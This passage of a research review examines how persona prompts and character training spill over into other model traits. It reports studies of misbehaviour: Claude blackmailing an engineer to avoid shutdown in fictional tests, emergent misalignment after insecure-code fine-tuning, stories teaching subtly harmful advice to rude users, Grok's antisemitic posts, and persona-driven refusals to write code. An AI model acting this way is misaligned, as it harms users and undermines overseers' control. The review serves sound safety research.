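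The researchers induced each trait in four ways: a system prompt instructing the model to show it, eight example answers placed before the question, fine-tuning on 50 such answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for answers that score highly on the trait. The models were Qwen3.5-9B, its base model and the much larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B. The researchers used all four methods only on Qwen3.5-9B, and did not use system prompts with the base model.

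Each trait had at least 100 test questions, and a judge model scored the answers from 0 to 100. A badly chosen question can create false spillover, for example if any power-hungry answer to it also has to be dishonest. The researchers therefore scored their reference answers on every trait's scale and replaced questions that shifted the scores for several unintended traits.

They define the spillover from trait A to trait B as follows:

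S(A → B) = (score for B after inducing A) − (score for B before)

score for B = (1/σ) × average of log[p / (1 − p)], where p = (judge's score + 0.5) / 101

The logarithm stretches the ends of the scale, so a rise from 50 to 75 counts about as much as a rise from 75 to 90. Dividing by σ, the standard deviation of these values for trait B, puts all the traits in the same units. If σ is 2 for power-seeking, and a prompt for narcissism raises every power-seeking score from 50 to 90, the spillover is about 1.1.

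System prompts raised 23 of the 24 traits in both models that received them. The exception was compliance with harmful requests, which fine-tuning and reinforcement learning did raise. Post-training apparently makes refusals harder to change with a plain instruction than the other traits, although role-play framing can still alter what a model refuses.

Across all methods, the average change in the other traits was typically about a quarter of the change in the intended trait (a median ratio of 0.27). The ratio stayed between 0.20 and 0.31 for every method, including system prompts. A prompt that raises its intended trait by 2 units would therefore move another trait up or down by about half a unit on average. Some of this is expected because traits such as power-seeking and self-preservation overlap in meaning. Random variation also raises the average a little, because the average counts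 the size of each change but ignores its direction.

The side effects of system prompts were similar in the two models, with a rank correlation of 0.83, compared with 0.71 for fine-tuning and 0.63 for reinforcement learning. A developer who has measured the side effects of a trait prompt on one model can therefore roughly predict them on another, at least if the prompt names the trait. A prompt such as "You are a ship's cook" names no trait, and its side effects may vary more between models.

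### Forecasting the side effects

Hunter and colleagues then tested several ways to forecast spillover from fine-tuning:

| Basis of the forecast | Rank correlation with the result |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on the other models | 0.71 |
| A system prompt for the same trait | 0.58 |
| The average effect of fine-tuning on other traits | 0.58 |
| Reinforcement learning on the same trait | 0.42 |
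| Claude Opus 5.5, best result | 0.35 |
| Fine-tuning on neutral text | 0.34 |
| Correlations between traits in people | 0.32 |
| The model's forecast about itself | 0.24 |

Testing a system prompt takes minutes and gives a useful preview of fine-tuning's effects. But the third forecast, which didn't take into account which trait the researchers had induced, did equally well. Some of the prompt's success may therefore come from changes that happen whatever the trait.

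Those common changes were large in Qwen3.5-9B. Fine-tuning on different traits tended to make the model claim sentience more, refuse fewer harmful requests and show less care for the user. Three datasets designed to teach no trait caused weaker changes in the same direction. The changes closely matched the differences between Qwen3.5-9B and its base model (a correlation of 0.88), so fine-tuning on almost anything seems to undo part of post-training. Prompting can't do this because it doesn't change the model's weights.

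Claude Opus 5.5 made its forecasts after reading the definitions, questions and scoring rules for every trait, without seeing any results. Its forecasts correlated with the actual changes at 0.21 to 0.35, depending on the theory it had to assume. The models forecast their own changes less accurately, but they got the direction right 60 per cent of the time, close to Claude's 64 per cent.

Human psychology was a poor guide to how fine-tuning for one trait affected others. Narcissistic people tend to score low on honesty and humility. Fine-tuning for honesty and humility lowered narcissism by 0.59, but fine-tuning for narcissism left honesty and humility almost unchanged. Training for cooperation made models less agreeable and less caring, and raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.84, perhaps because the models learned to go along with whoever was asking. Among traits that look harmless,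 training models to claim sentience had the largest worrying effect, raising self-preservation by 1.10. These figures all come from fine-tuning, and prompting for the same traits may have different effects.

When the researchers pooled the results from all four methods, the traits fell into three clusters that appeared in every model. The first includes narcissism, power-seeking, sycophancy and appetite for risk. The second has agreeableness and care for the user at one end and punitiveness and spite at the other. The third includes honesty, cooperation and rule-based ethics.

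These clusters partly resemble human personality, as the persona selection model would predict. But Hunter and colleagues consider the model incomplete, because inducing the same trait by a different method changed the side effects. The model's defenders could reply that an instruction to be narcissistic and fifty narcissistic answers are different evidence about the speaker, and so select different characters. They would then need to specify in advance which character each method selects.

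The study is also limited because the researchers ran each combination only once and capped answers at 512 tokens. On a sample of 1,200 answers, a second judge model's scores had a correlation of 0.92 with the first's, so the results probably don't depend much on the choice of judge.

### Attributes, models and wordings

A persona may also state a fact about someone without naming a trait. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 57 such attributes, with statements such as "You accept moderate risk" and "You use a wheelchair for mobility." After each statement, the model read a short situation and chose between two answers. The questions covered opinions, everyday decisions and judgements of other people's behaviour.

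The researchers measured each choice in log odds:

log odds = log(probability of A / probability of B)

The log odds of A are 0 when the answers are equally likely, about 1.39 when A has an 80 per cent chance, and about −1.39 when A has a 20 per cent chance. The effect of an attribute is the change in log odds when only that attribute changes. If describing someone as a risk-taker instead of cautious raises the chance of A from 50 to 80 per cent, the effect is about 1.39.

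Zhou and colleagues compared these effects in seven pairs of open models, each made up of a base model and its post-trained version. Two pairs share a base model. Multiplying an effect in the base model by its "gain" gives the effect in the post-trained version, so an effect that rises from 0.5 to 1.0 has a gain of 2. The simplest forecast uses one gain for everything. A more detailed forecast uses a separate gain for each attribute on each of the three kinds of question, 171 in all. The researchers calculated the gains from 181 questions and tested them on 45 new ones.

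Persona effects were fairly predictable within a model. A single gain removed 62 to 79 per cent of the squared error that would result from assuming no effect. Separate gains improved on this significantly in two of the seven pairs, OLMo-3 and Qwen2.5, but the improvement was small, cutting the typical error in OLMo-3 by about 4 per cent. It came from uneven changes, such as those in the first stage of OLMo-3's post-training, which strengthened the effect in 157 of the 171 combinations of attribute and question type but weakened the effect of gender in all three question types.

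The detailed pattern was much less useful for other pairs of models. Zhou and colleagues took the 171 gains from one pair, adjusted only their overall strength, and used them to forecast another. The forecast was worse than with a single gain in 40 of 42 cases, significantly so in 29. Giving the borrowed pattern less weight removed the significant losses but brought no clear benefit.

Rewording the prompt caused a similar problem. In all six pairs tested, gains recalculated for the new wording did better than old gains adjusted for strength. Replacing only the sample questions before the test question did less harm, and the old pattern remained useful in four of the six.

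This need not conflict with the close agreement that Hunter and colleagues found between two models, because a rank correlation ignores the size of effects and their prompts demanded strong, named traits. Zhou and colleagues also predicted one model's persona effects directly from another's, which removed a median of 47 per cent of the squared error. The broad pattern of a persona's effects therefore carries over between models better than the details do.

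*Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026) similarly reports that some persona effects depend on the prompt's wording. It compared the advice a model gave under three versions of a prompt that assigned it the persona of a native speaker of some language. The main effects kept their direction under all three versions, but others, such as those on conflict and prosocial language, were significant under only some.

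A trait's effect also depends on the rest of the prompt. When Zhou and colleagues inserted a trait into a full profile of an invented person, it had only 2 to 10 per cent of the effect it had alone. They measured this in base models and could not tell whether the cause was competition from the other details, or the prompt's length and the trait's position. If the result holds for chatbots, calling Edda blunt in the middle of a long biography may change little.

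These effects also do not reliably match the opinions of real people. On American survey questions, models were right 57 to 70 per cent of the time when predicting which of two groups would favour an answer, while two random halves of the human respondents agreed with each other 95 per cent of the time.

### Self-description and behaviour

An easier way to check a persona is to ask the model to describe itself. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) tested how well such answers predict behaviour. They gave 12 models either an agreeable or a self-controlled persona, then had them fill in standard personality questionnaires.

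They also tested behaviour that psychologists link to each trait. With the agreeable persona, the model answered a moral dilemma, then saw it again alongside a user's opposing opinion, and the researchers recorded whether it changed its answer. With the self-controlled persona, the model played a game in which turning over more cards can win more points but risks a heavy loss.

The researchers measured how well each score predicted whether a persona was present. In their main result for the agreeable persona, a rise of one standard deviation in self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that the persona was present by about 52, while the same rise in sycophancy multiplied them by only 1.03. Across three ways of writing the persona, sycophancy was at best a weak sign of it, and risk-taking in the card game did not reliably predict the self-controlled persona.

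The contrast between the questionnaire and behavioural results is weaker evidence than it looks. A questionnaire that asks whether the model is agreeable nearly repeats the prompt, so the model can score high by doing little more than reading the prompt. The behavioural test also assumes that agreeable people give way on moral dilemmas. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* that even in humans, broad traits rarely correlate above 0.2 with a particular behaviour.

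The second study therefore tested 11 models with questions about specific intentions, such as whether they would turn cards carefully in a particular game. It covered risk-taking, sycophancy, implicit bias and honesty, measured by how well a model's confidence matched its accuracy. For sycophancy, the correlation between stated intentions and behaviour was 0.47 when the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, but −0.07 when they were in separate conversations. Apparently, having the earlier answers in the conversation had influenced the models' behaviour. The correlation for honesty fell less, from 0.67 to 0.53.

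Kocielnik and colleagues then gave the models 30 varied character descriptions. Self-descriptions became more consistent between conversations, but they still barely predicted sycophancy (a correlation of 0.09), and the correlation for honesty fell to 0.38. The characters who claimed to be more honest were not reliably the ones who behaved more honestly. The personas may still have changed behaviour, because these correlations measure only how well self-descriptions match it.

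Self-descriptions have other weaknesses. *Beyond Persona Prompting* (2026) cites earlier findings that rewording a questionnaire or reordering its options changes the scores, and that models lean towards desirable answers once they infer that someone is assessing their personality. Interviewing a ship's cook persona about computers might therefore be a poor way to predict whether it will refuse to write code. Holding the interview in a separate conversation would at least keep the answers from influencing the task.

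### Prompts that changed test scores

In other experiments, answers to ethical and factual questions changed more clearly. In *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models*, Fitz, Romero and colleagues (2025) tested five models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, with system prompts made of strings of adjectives. The prompt for low conscientiousness included the words "extremely irresponsible, extremely lazy".

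That prompt lowered scores on questions about morality and common misconceptions, and worsened results on a test of whether models keep an answer when a user disputes it. It also lowered scores on the MMLU exam. A careless character might get moral questions wrong for the same reason it gets history questions wrong, without having different values. But carelessness can't explain all of the effect, because some models' MMLU scores hardly changed while their scores on the safety tests did.

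One of the reported losses was a lower score on WMDP, a test of knowledge that could help someone build weapons. A model that answers fewer of those questions correctly is, if anything, less dangerous, so this drop is not obviously a loss of safety.

The prompts were also far more extreme than most personas. Few companies would tell a chatbot to be extremely negligent. Han and colleagues, by contrast, used an agreeable persona and found little change in sycophancy. The two results are compatible if behaviour changes mainly when a prompt is extreme or describes conduct that the test measures directly.

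### Toxic language in 2023

Early chatbots were easier to influence with personas. In *Toxicity in ChatGPT*, Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues (2023) told the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo to speak exactly like each of 90 people or types of person. They asked it to say something, usually something bad, about countries, religions, professions and other subjects. Software rated each answer's toxicity from 0 to 1, and the researchers kept the highest rating from five attempts. They also measured how often the model answered such requests instead of declining.

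| Persona | Toxicity | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 13% |
| "A good person" | 0.06 | 17% |
| "A normal person" | 0.14 | 38% |
| Business figures | 0.15 | 52% |
| Dictators | 0.40 | 86% |
| "A bad person" | 0.62 | 96% |

The last row mostly shows the model following instructions, since a bad person is expected to say hateful things. The rows for a normal person and for business figures are better evidence of spillover. Those personas made the model three or four times as likely to answer, but its answers were only slightly more toxic. When the model declined, it usually said that, as an AI language model, it could not use hurtful language. A normal person has no reason to say that, so replacing the AI identity with a persona may also have removed the refusal.

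These rates are weak evidence about current models. In the 2026 experiments by Hunter and colleagues, even a system prompt written to make models comply with harmful requests did not make them comply.

### The Grok episode

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that replies to posts on the social network X, showed a similar failure in deployment. On 8 July 2025 it posted antisemitic messages, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.

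xAI blamed the instructions given to the bot. Its statement, which appears in The Post Millennial's *Grok apologizes for update that spawned antisemitic, racist posts*, says that an update late on 7 July accidentally brought back some outdated instructions, which remained active for 16 hours. xAI then tested different versions of the instructions to find the lines responsible.

xAI concluded that three lines in Grok's instructions had led it to set aside its core values for the sake of an engaging answer, and to reinforce hate speech already present in a thread. Willison (2025) reproduces the lines. One begins "You tell it like it is" and describes Grok as unafraid to offend people who are politically correct. Another is an instruction to reflect the tone, context and language of the post Grok is answering. The third is an instruction to reply "just like a human" and keep the reply engaging.

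None of the three lines mentions Jews or Hitler, and only the first describes a character. The episode therefore combines spillover with following instructions, since a bot told to match the tone of an extremist post will sound extreme. The same prompt could have seemed harmless in a test that used only friendly posts.

Other causes may have contributed. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI had also changed Grok's main system prompt that week. The new version included instructions to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if Grok could substantiate them. xAI said the fault was independent of the underlying language model, but a model can only draw on what it has learned when it follows an instruction, so another model given the same three lines might only have been rude.

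### From short answers to real tasks

Choosing the ethical option on a test is different from acting ethically during a task. The test shows that the model can recognise the better answer in character, but the question signals that ethics is at issue, which real tasks seldom do. A test of honesty might therefore miss the unsupported details that personas added in the open-ended tasks that Ji and colleagues studied.

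Another weakness of forced choices is that the probabilities of the first token, A or B, can differ from what a model writes when it answers freely. Zhou and colleagues looked only at these probabilities, and they acknowledge this limitation.

The task can also influence a model's behaviour more than the persona does. In *The Story Shapes the Agent*, Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026) built three text games with the same rules but different stories: a disease outbreak on an island, a computer fault at a company and a diamond theft in a mansion. In each game the model investigated by reading documents, talking to characters, running tests or moving around. Three models played 1,890 sessions with ten personas, such as a methodical person or one who commits quickly.

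The story explained 5 to 31 times as much of the variation in how much models read, talked and tested as the persona did. Models talked more in the medical story, read more in the computer story and ran more tests in the crime story. In two of the three stories, the favoured action tended to be associated with failure in most of the models, so these habits were not simply good strategy.

Within a single story, however, the persona could matter a great deal. In the outbreak game, Llama 3.1 70B's success rate ranged from 0 to 100 per cent depending on the persona. But the same persona behaved differently in another story. Software trained to recognise the ten personas in one game identified them correctly in another only 10.4 per cent of the time, while guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time.

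The few personas that carried over between stories were those whose descriptions named an action available in the games. A persona who "prefers learning through conversation" talked more in every story, while one who thinks in high-level patterns had no consistent habit. Removing the action words from a persona that had carried over well, while keeping its psychological content, reduced its consistency between stories by 95 per cent. The model seems to be following an instruction more than simulating a whole person, who would presumably stay sociable without those words.

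The personas described learning styles, so a character with strong moral views might be more consistent. The story's influence also depends on how much the three stories differ. Still, a company that wants an agent to act carefully would do better to write "check the customer's record before issuing a refund" than to describe the agent as conscientious. It would also do better to test the agent on refunds than to ask whether it is careful.

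## How training a persona differs from prompting one

A persona prompt affects only the conversations that contain it. If a company deletes the system prompt line that tells its chatbot to play a ship's cook, the next conversation begins with the default assistant. Fine-tuning changes the network's weights, the numbers it uses to compute every token, so it can affect every conversation, whatever the system prompt contains.

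A trained persona is harder to confine than a prompted one. A company can run a sarcastic friend and a patient tutor on the same model by switching prompts, but if it trains the model to be sarcastic, the tutor may be sarcastic too. The company could train a separate copy for each character, but it would then have to rely on testing each copy, because nobody can check weights for stray hints by reading them, the way they can check a biography in a prompt.

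### Trained characters under pressure

AI companies train their assistants' manner and values, a practice known as character training, but they don't publish the full details. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) released a public version in *Open Character Training*. They trained three small models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B) to take on each of 11 characters, including sarcastic, loving and malicious ones.

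The method starts from a persona prompt of about ten first-person statements, which the researchers wrote for each character. They put these in the system prompt of a larger model, which then answered many requests in character. The small model answered the same requests without a persona. Training the small model on these pairs made the in-character answers more probable and its own plain answers less probable. It then wrote 10,000 texts about itself, such as an encyclopedia-style biography, and held 2,000 conversations with itself, and the researchers trained it again on those.

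One study tested whether the characters would hold by sending each model 500 requests with added instructions, such as to forget role-play and answer as its real self. A classifier then predicted which of the 11 characters had written each answer. Prompted characters often reverted to the generic assistant. Steered characters held up much better in Llama and Gemma but poorly in Qwen, and trained characters did best on average.

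The test favours training somewhat. A model trained to be sarcastic can follow an instruction to be its real self by staying sarcastic, whereas a model prompted to be sarcastic receives two conflicting instructions. The result is good evidence that training changed the default character, but weaker evidence that the character would survive a direct instruction to stop being sarcastic.

Another of their tests is closer to persona drift. The original, untrained model answered the first request as an ordinary assistant. The user then wrote "Tell me more", and a trained model gave the next reply. The table shows how well the classifier recognised the intended character, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

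| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of answers only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Pairs, then self-written texts | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

The self-written texts therefore made the characters much less likely to copy the manner of an earlier reply. The researchers did not test prompted characters, and they asked only one follow-up question, so the result may not hold over a hundred rounds.

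Training also had side effects. The statements described only the traits the researchers wanted, but the models also became less likely to choose opposing traits when given two to choose between and adopt one. Maiya and colleagues ran five standard tests of ability, none of which involved programming. They report little or no effect except in the malicious character, whose training encouraged subtly wrong answers. But in their results for Qwen, the loving character lowered the model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 54.7 to 47.4 per cent, and raised its score on a test of working out what pronouns refer to from 59.5 to 70.0 per cent. Both changes are well outside the margins of error.

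### Keeping a voice through a meeting

*Point of Order* (Merrill and Srivastava, 2025) compared prompting and fine-tuning over longer exchanges. It used transcripts from an American appeals court, a school board in Virginia and a district council in New Zealand, and had models play the real participants in simulated meetings. The prompted models received a description of the person, sample remarks and statistics about how the person talked. The fine-tuned models were also trained on the transcripts.

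A classifier tried to work out which participant each simulated remark was meant to come from. With prompts alone, it was right 15 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the model, and fine-tuning raised this to between 23 and 31 per cent. The researchers also measured how much this accuracy changed as a meeting went on:

| Model | Change with a prompt only | Change after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
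| GPT-OSS-120B | −0.18 | −0.05 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.04 | −0.09 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | −0.10 | +0.10 |

Fine-tuning reduced the average change, ignoring direction, from 0.11 to 0.08. But results varied by model. One improved clearly, another got slightly worse, and a third became more recognisable as the meeting continued. Merrill and Srivastava suggest that later turns look more like the training examples, which always included some preceding dialogue. When they labelled each remark with its purpose, such as calling a vote, fine-tuning reduced the average change more, from 0.09 to 0.05.

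The models saw at most 1,024 tokens of the preceding discussion, so the prompted characters in GPT-OSS and Qwen faded without a very large amount of text after the prompt. This is some evidence that attention decay doesn't fully explain drift. The low accuracy also shows that a voice can be steady without closely resembling the person it imitates.

### From insecure code to a bad character

Fine-tuning can also produce an unintended character. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on answers containing insecure code. The models learned to write such code, but they also became more likely to promote anti-human views in conversations unrelated to programming, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

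Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, reproduced the effect in GPT-4.1 and measured it by the average probability of a misaligned answer. Fine-tuning on a matching set of secure code examples did not cause it, so fine-tuning alone does not explain the effect. They also found it after training on answers that cheat a grading system and, separately, on unpopular tastes in art, music and literature, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Training on popular tastes did not cause it.

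Bad recorder music harms nobody, so these models cannot simply have generalised a harmful habit. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model still associates the answers with ill will and moves away from the default assistant. Perhaps people who say they love out-of-tune recorders are often trying to provoke someone.

After narrow fine-tuning, some questions also draw many more misaligned answers than others. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the activations a question produced before the fine-tuning partly predicted how aligned the answer would be afterwards. The model's existing associations with a question therefore seem to affect whether the new character appears in its answer.

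Emergent misalignment, in which training a model on insecure code gives it a bad character, doesn't imply that a bad character makes a model write bad code. Even if most people who deliberately plant security holes are malicious, most malicious people have never written a program. These models do write insecure programs after training, but that is what their training examples taught them to do.

To show that a persona changes code, researchers would have to train a character on data that contains no code, then run the programs it writes. Maiya and colleagues have published their trained models, including the malicious one, so this test would take fairly little work.

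### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

Tan and colleagues also found that a simple method they call inoculation prompting prevents most of the spread. Before fine-tuning, they add a system prompt to the training examples to request the unwanted trait. They remove this prompt when they use the model.

The researchers first tested this on short mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained on these answers picks up both habits. When the researchers put "You always speak in Spanish" in front of every training example, the model learned to write in capitals but still answered in English once the prompt was removed. When they used an instruction about capitals instead, the model learned to answer in Spanish but wrote in ordinary lower case.

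In tests of emergent misalignment, using the persona prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant." during training greatly reduced misaligned answers from models trained on insecure code, cheating or unpopular tastes. The models still learned the narrow behaviour, so the one trained on insecure code kept writing it. A prompt describing a model whose code often has a subtle error also worked, but a very similar prompt that left out the error did not, and neither did an irrelevant string of characters.

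Tan and colleagues think the prompt works by making the examples less surprising to the model. Standard fine-tuning raises the score of the correct next token with a push proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. If the next word is Spanish and the model gives it a probability of 1 per cent, the push is 0.99. If the prompt raises the probability to 95 per cent, the push falls to 0.05, so training does less to make the model speak Spanish in general.

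A second paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), supports this account. It reports that prompts that bring out a trait more strongly before training tend to protect better against that trait. When the training answers were both playful and brief, a model trained with a prompt asking for brevity became almost as playful as one trained without the prompt, but hardly any briefer. If a prompt brought out more of a trait than the training examples contained, training could push the model away from that trait.

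In another experiment, Tan and colleagues taught Qwen2.5 7B that an invented assistant called Alice writes in capitals and another called Bob speaks Spanish. Prompts that relied on these associations worked as inoculation only after the model had learned them. A persona's name can therefore account for a habit in the training data, as long as the model already connects the two.

Inoculation doesn't remove the unwanted character entirely. Telling an inoculated model "You write insecure code" could still bring out broad misalignment, although that sentence had not appeared in training and does not ask for malice. Tan and colleagues cannot explain this. A persona prompt written long after training could therefore bring out a character that the developer's ordinary tests did not reveal.

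### Predicting how far a trained persona spreads

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, looked for a rule linking how strongly a model learns a persona to how far the persona spreads. They fine-tuned five models with up to 14 billion parameters. In one set of experiments, they trained the models to give unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports, then asked them about other subjects, such as cooking and home repairs. In another set, they trained the models to flatter users who asked for legal or medical advice.

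The rates inside and outside the training topic fell close to a straight line once the researchers had applied a probit transform. This converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. A rate of 50 per cent becomes 0, 84 per cent becomes 1 and 97.7 per cent becomes 2. The line is

Φ⁻¹(rate outside the topic) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate inside the topic)

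where Φ⁻¹ is the transform, α is the intercept and β is the slope.

Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 84 per cent of medical questions, which is 1 on the probit scale. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained only the earliest three layers on medical advice, the slope for do-it-yourself questions was 0.63. With an invented intercept of −0.5, the predicted value for do-it-yourself questions is −0.5 + 0.63 × 1 = 0.13, which means unsafe answers to about 55 per cent of them.

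The line was similar across models, and changing the usual training settings mostly moved a model along it. Gentler training therefore reduced the spread mainly because the model learned less of the persona. A line fitted to four models explained a median of 94 per cent of the variation in the fifth for flattery and 67 per cent for unsafe advice. This makes it useful for prediction, but there are exceptions. After training on extreme sports, one model's slope for medical questions was 0.16, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the others.

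Training only the last three layers did change the slope from medical to do-it-yourself advice, lowering it to 0.37. In the worked example, with the same intercept, the rate outside the topic would be 45 per cent instead of 55. If the model gave unsafe answers to 97.7 per cent of medical questions, the gap would widen, with a rate of 59 per cent instead of 78. If it gave them to fewer than half, the comparison would reverse, which may be why Mukherjee and colleagues claim a benefit only once a model has learned the behaviour well.

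In the unsafe-advice experiments, later layers gave lower slopes than early ones for all ten pairs of topics. The choice of layers hardly mattered for flattery, which was about as common outside the topic as inside it.

All of these experiments used advice. One topic was cybersecurity, but the models only answered questions about it and wrote no programs that anyone ran. The pattern may not hold across tasks as different as conversation and coding.

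### Traits from people in stories

A model can even pick up a persona from characters who aren't assistants. In the main experiment of *Story Imprinting*, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which one person helps another with an everyday problem. In 100 of the stories, the person asking for help becomes insulting, and the helper responds with friendly but subtly harmful advice.

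Afterwards, another model played a user who asked GPT-4.1 for advice. When the user turned rude partway through, GPT-4.1 gave harmful advice in 16 per cent of conversations, compared with 0.9 per cent after training on harmless stories alone. It never gave harmful advice when the user stayed polite. The model had learned this conditional behaviour from fewer than 2 per cent of the stories and applied it in a kind of conversation the training did not include.

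In another experiment, the stories only hinted that a helper disliked spreadsheets. The helper gave good advice about them, but the narration mentioned hesitant fingers and other signs of reluctance. After training on these stories, Kimi K2.6 became less likely to choose spreadsheet tasks.

To find out which characters influence the assistant most, the researchers gave different habits to different kinds of characters. Helpful characters responded to the word "don't" by talking about bees, and dismissive ones by talking about crows. The default assistant mostly adopted the bee habit. When a system prompt made the model unhelpful and dismissive, it adopted dismissive characters' habits more often.

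That last result suggests how training can cause a side effect that appears only under a particular prompt. If a model's training text contained many librarians who were nervous about computers, a librarian prompt might make the model nervous about computers as well as fond of books. This could explain Claude Opus 4.8's refusals to program when playing Linnea, though nobody has traced those refusals to training text.

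The sabotage experiment also comes closest to showing that training a character can affect coding. The stories were about topics such as trips, household projects and parenting, while coding was one of the six subjects tested. But the 16 per cent is an average over all six, and the judge looked for harmful advice in conversations and did not run any code.

### The goblins

OpenAI saw a trained persona spread in its own products. After it released GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" became 175 per cent more common in ChatGPT's answers and "gremlin" 52 per cent more common. The increase grew with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI then noticed that mentions of the creatures were concentrated in answers from the Nerdy personality. Nerdy produced 2.5 per cent of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of goblins, nearly 80 times as many per response as in the rest of ChatGPT's responses.

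The goblins in the model's answers came from reinforcement learning, not from the Nerdy prompt, which does not mention them. OpenAI had rewarded answers that suited the Nerdy personality. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets it checked, that reward tended to score answers with goblins or gremlins higher than other answers to the same problem.

OpenAI gave this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but mentions of the creatures also rose without the prompt, by nearly the same proportion. For example, if mentions under Nerdy had tripled from 1 in 100 answers to 3 in 100, mentions elsewhere might have tripled from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000. The creatures remained much rarer outside Nerdy, but the reward had clearly affected answers beyond the persona it was meant for.

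Some of the later spread may have come directly from training data. Developers often reuse a model's answers as training examples, and OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples it had used to fine-tune GPT-5.5. A model can pick up these words from such examples without learning anything about a nerdy character. OpenAI's comparison with and without the prompt during training is better evidence of spillover from the persona itself.

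OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. By then it had begun training GPT-5.5. That model never had a Nerdy setting, but it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did, and OpenAI's employees soon noticed them in Codex, its coding tool. The company added a line to Codex's instructions to suppress them, using a prompt to counter behaviour that came from training.

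The case shows a persona's style appearing in a coding product. Mentioning a goblin in an explanation or a comment doesn't change what a program does, and OpenAI reports no measurement of code quality, so it is unclear whether the product got better or worse at coding.

### Training that stayed narrow

Anthropic has had nearly the opposite problem, where good behaviour failed to spread. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to stop Claude from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, such as one in which it can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. The safety examples used to train the Claude 4 models were mostly ordinary chats. These had been enough for a chatbot, but the models still misbehaved when acting as agents with tools.

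The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts that closely resembled the test and in which the assistant always behaved well. The rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. They then generated new answers to dilemmas like those in the test, using a system prompt that encouraged ethical reflection, and removed the prompt before training. These answers tended to explain why the assistant would not misbehave, and training on them reduced the rate to about 3 per cent. With nearly three times as much data, it fell to about 1 per cent.

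A much smaller set of examples did equally well. In these, the user faced an ethical dilemma and Claude gave advice, which was quite unlike the test. The quality of the advice was crucial. The model misbehaved 19 per cent of the time when the researchers left out a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution Anthropic had written for Claude. The rewriting may have improved the answers in several ways, so it's not certain that the reasons made the difference.

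A low score on the test did not always mean better behaviour elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on dilemmas like those in the test, almost never blackmailed anyone. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained with the broader methods.

Documents about Claude's character and stories about well-behaved AIs together also cut the blackmail rate in one experiment from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not about blackmail. Anthropic doesn't regard the problem as solved. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

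### Why some training spreads and some doesn't

These results come from different models, traits and tests, so comparing them can only suggest why they differ. One possible reason is that the examples imply different things about the speaker. An assistant that keeps working without mentioning an opportunity for blackmail may be principled, or may not have noticed the opportunity. An assistant that explains why blackmail would be wrong is probably principled, and a principled character behaves well in other situations too. The persona selection model would predict that training on the second kind of example improves behaviour more broadly.

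Inoculation prompting fits the same idea. Insecure code suggests malice when the user asked for ordinary code, but much less so when the instructions asked for a malicious assistant, because obedience is then enough to explain it. Kutasov and colleagues found something like the reverse when they put a prompt encouraging ruthlessness in front of very well-behaved answers. Training on these reduced misbehaviour more than training on the same answers without the prompt. Behaving well despite that prompt is stronger evidence of good character. Tan and colleagues' account would predict the same result, because the good behaviour is also more surprising to the model.

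The kind of trait probably matters too. A model can use a favourite metaphor or flatter the user in almost any answer, but it can only refuse to commit blackmail when blackmail is possible. This could explain why goblin metaphors spread so easily, but not why training on insecure code changed answers about other subjects.

The effect of training also depends on whether a new situation brings out the trained character. Kutasov and colleagues found that adding tool descriptions to ordinary safety training made Claude behave better as an agent, even though the tools were of no use for the requests. The descriptions made the training conversations look a little more like an agent's work, which may have helped the model apply the same character to both.

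Changing the AI's name can have a similar effect. In one of the fictional dilemmas, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The researchers chose the other names at random, so the names probably didn't suggest a villain. The researchers think the model partly detached from the character shaped by safety training and fell back on expectations from its pre-training text about how an AI behaves in a dramatic story. A company that renames its assistant in a persona prompt could weaken its trained values in the same way, even if the prompt doesn't mention ethics.

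Later training has not fully closed that gap. Claude Opus 4.5 still answers differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think, so it seems to have learned some things about Claude that it does not apply to itself.
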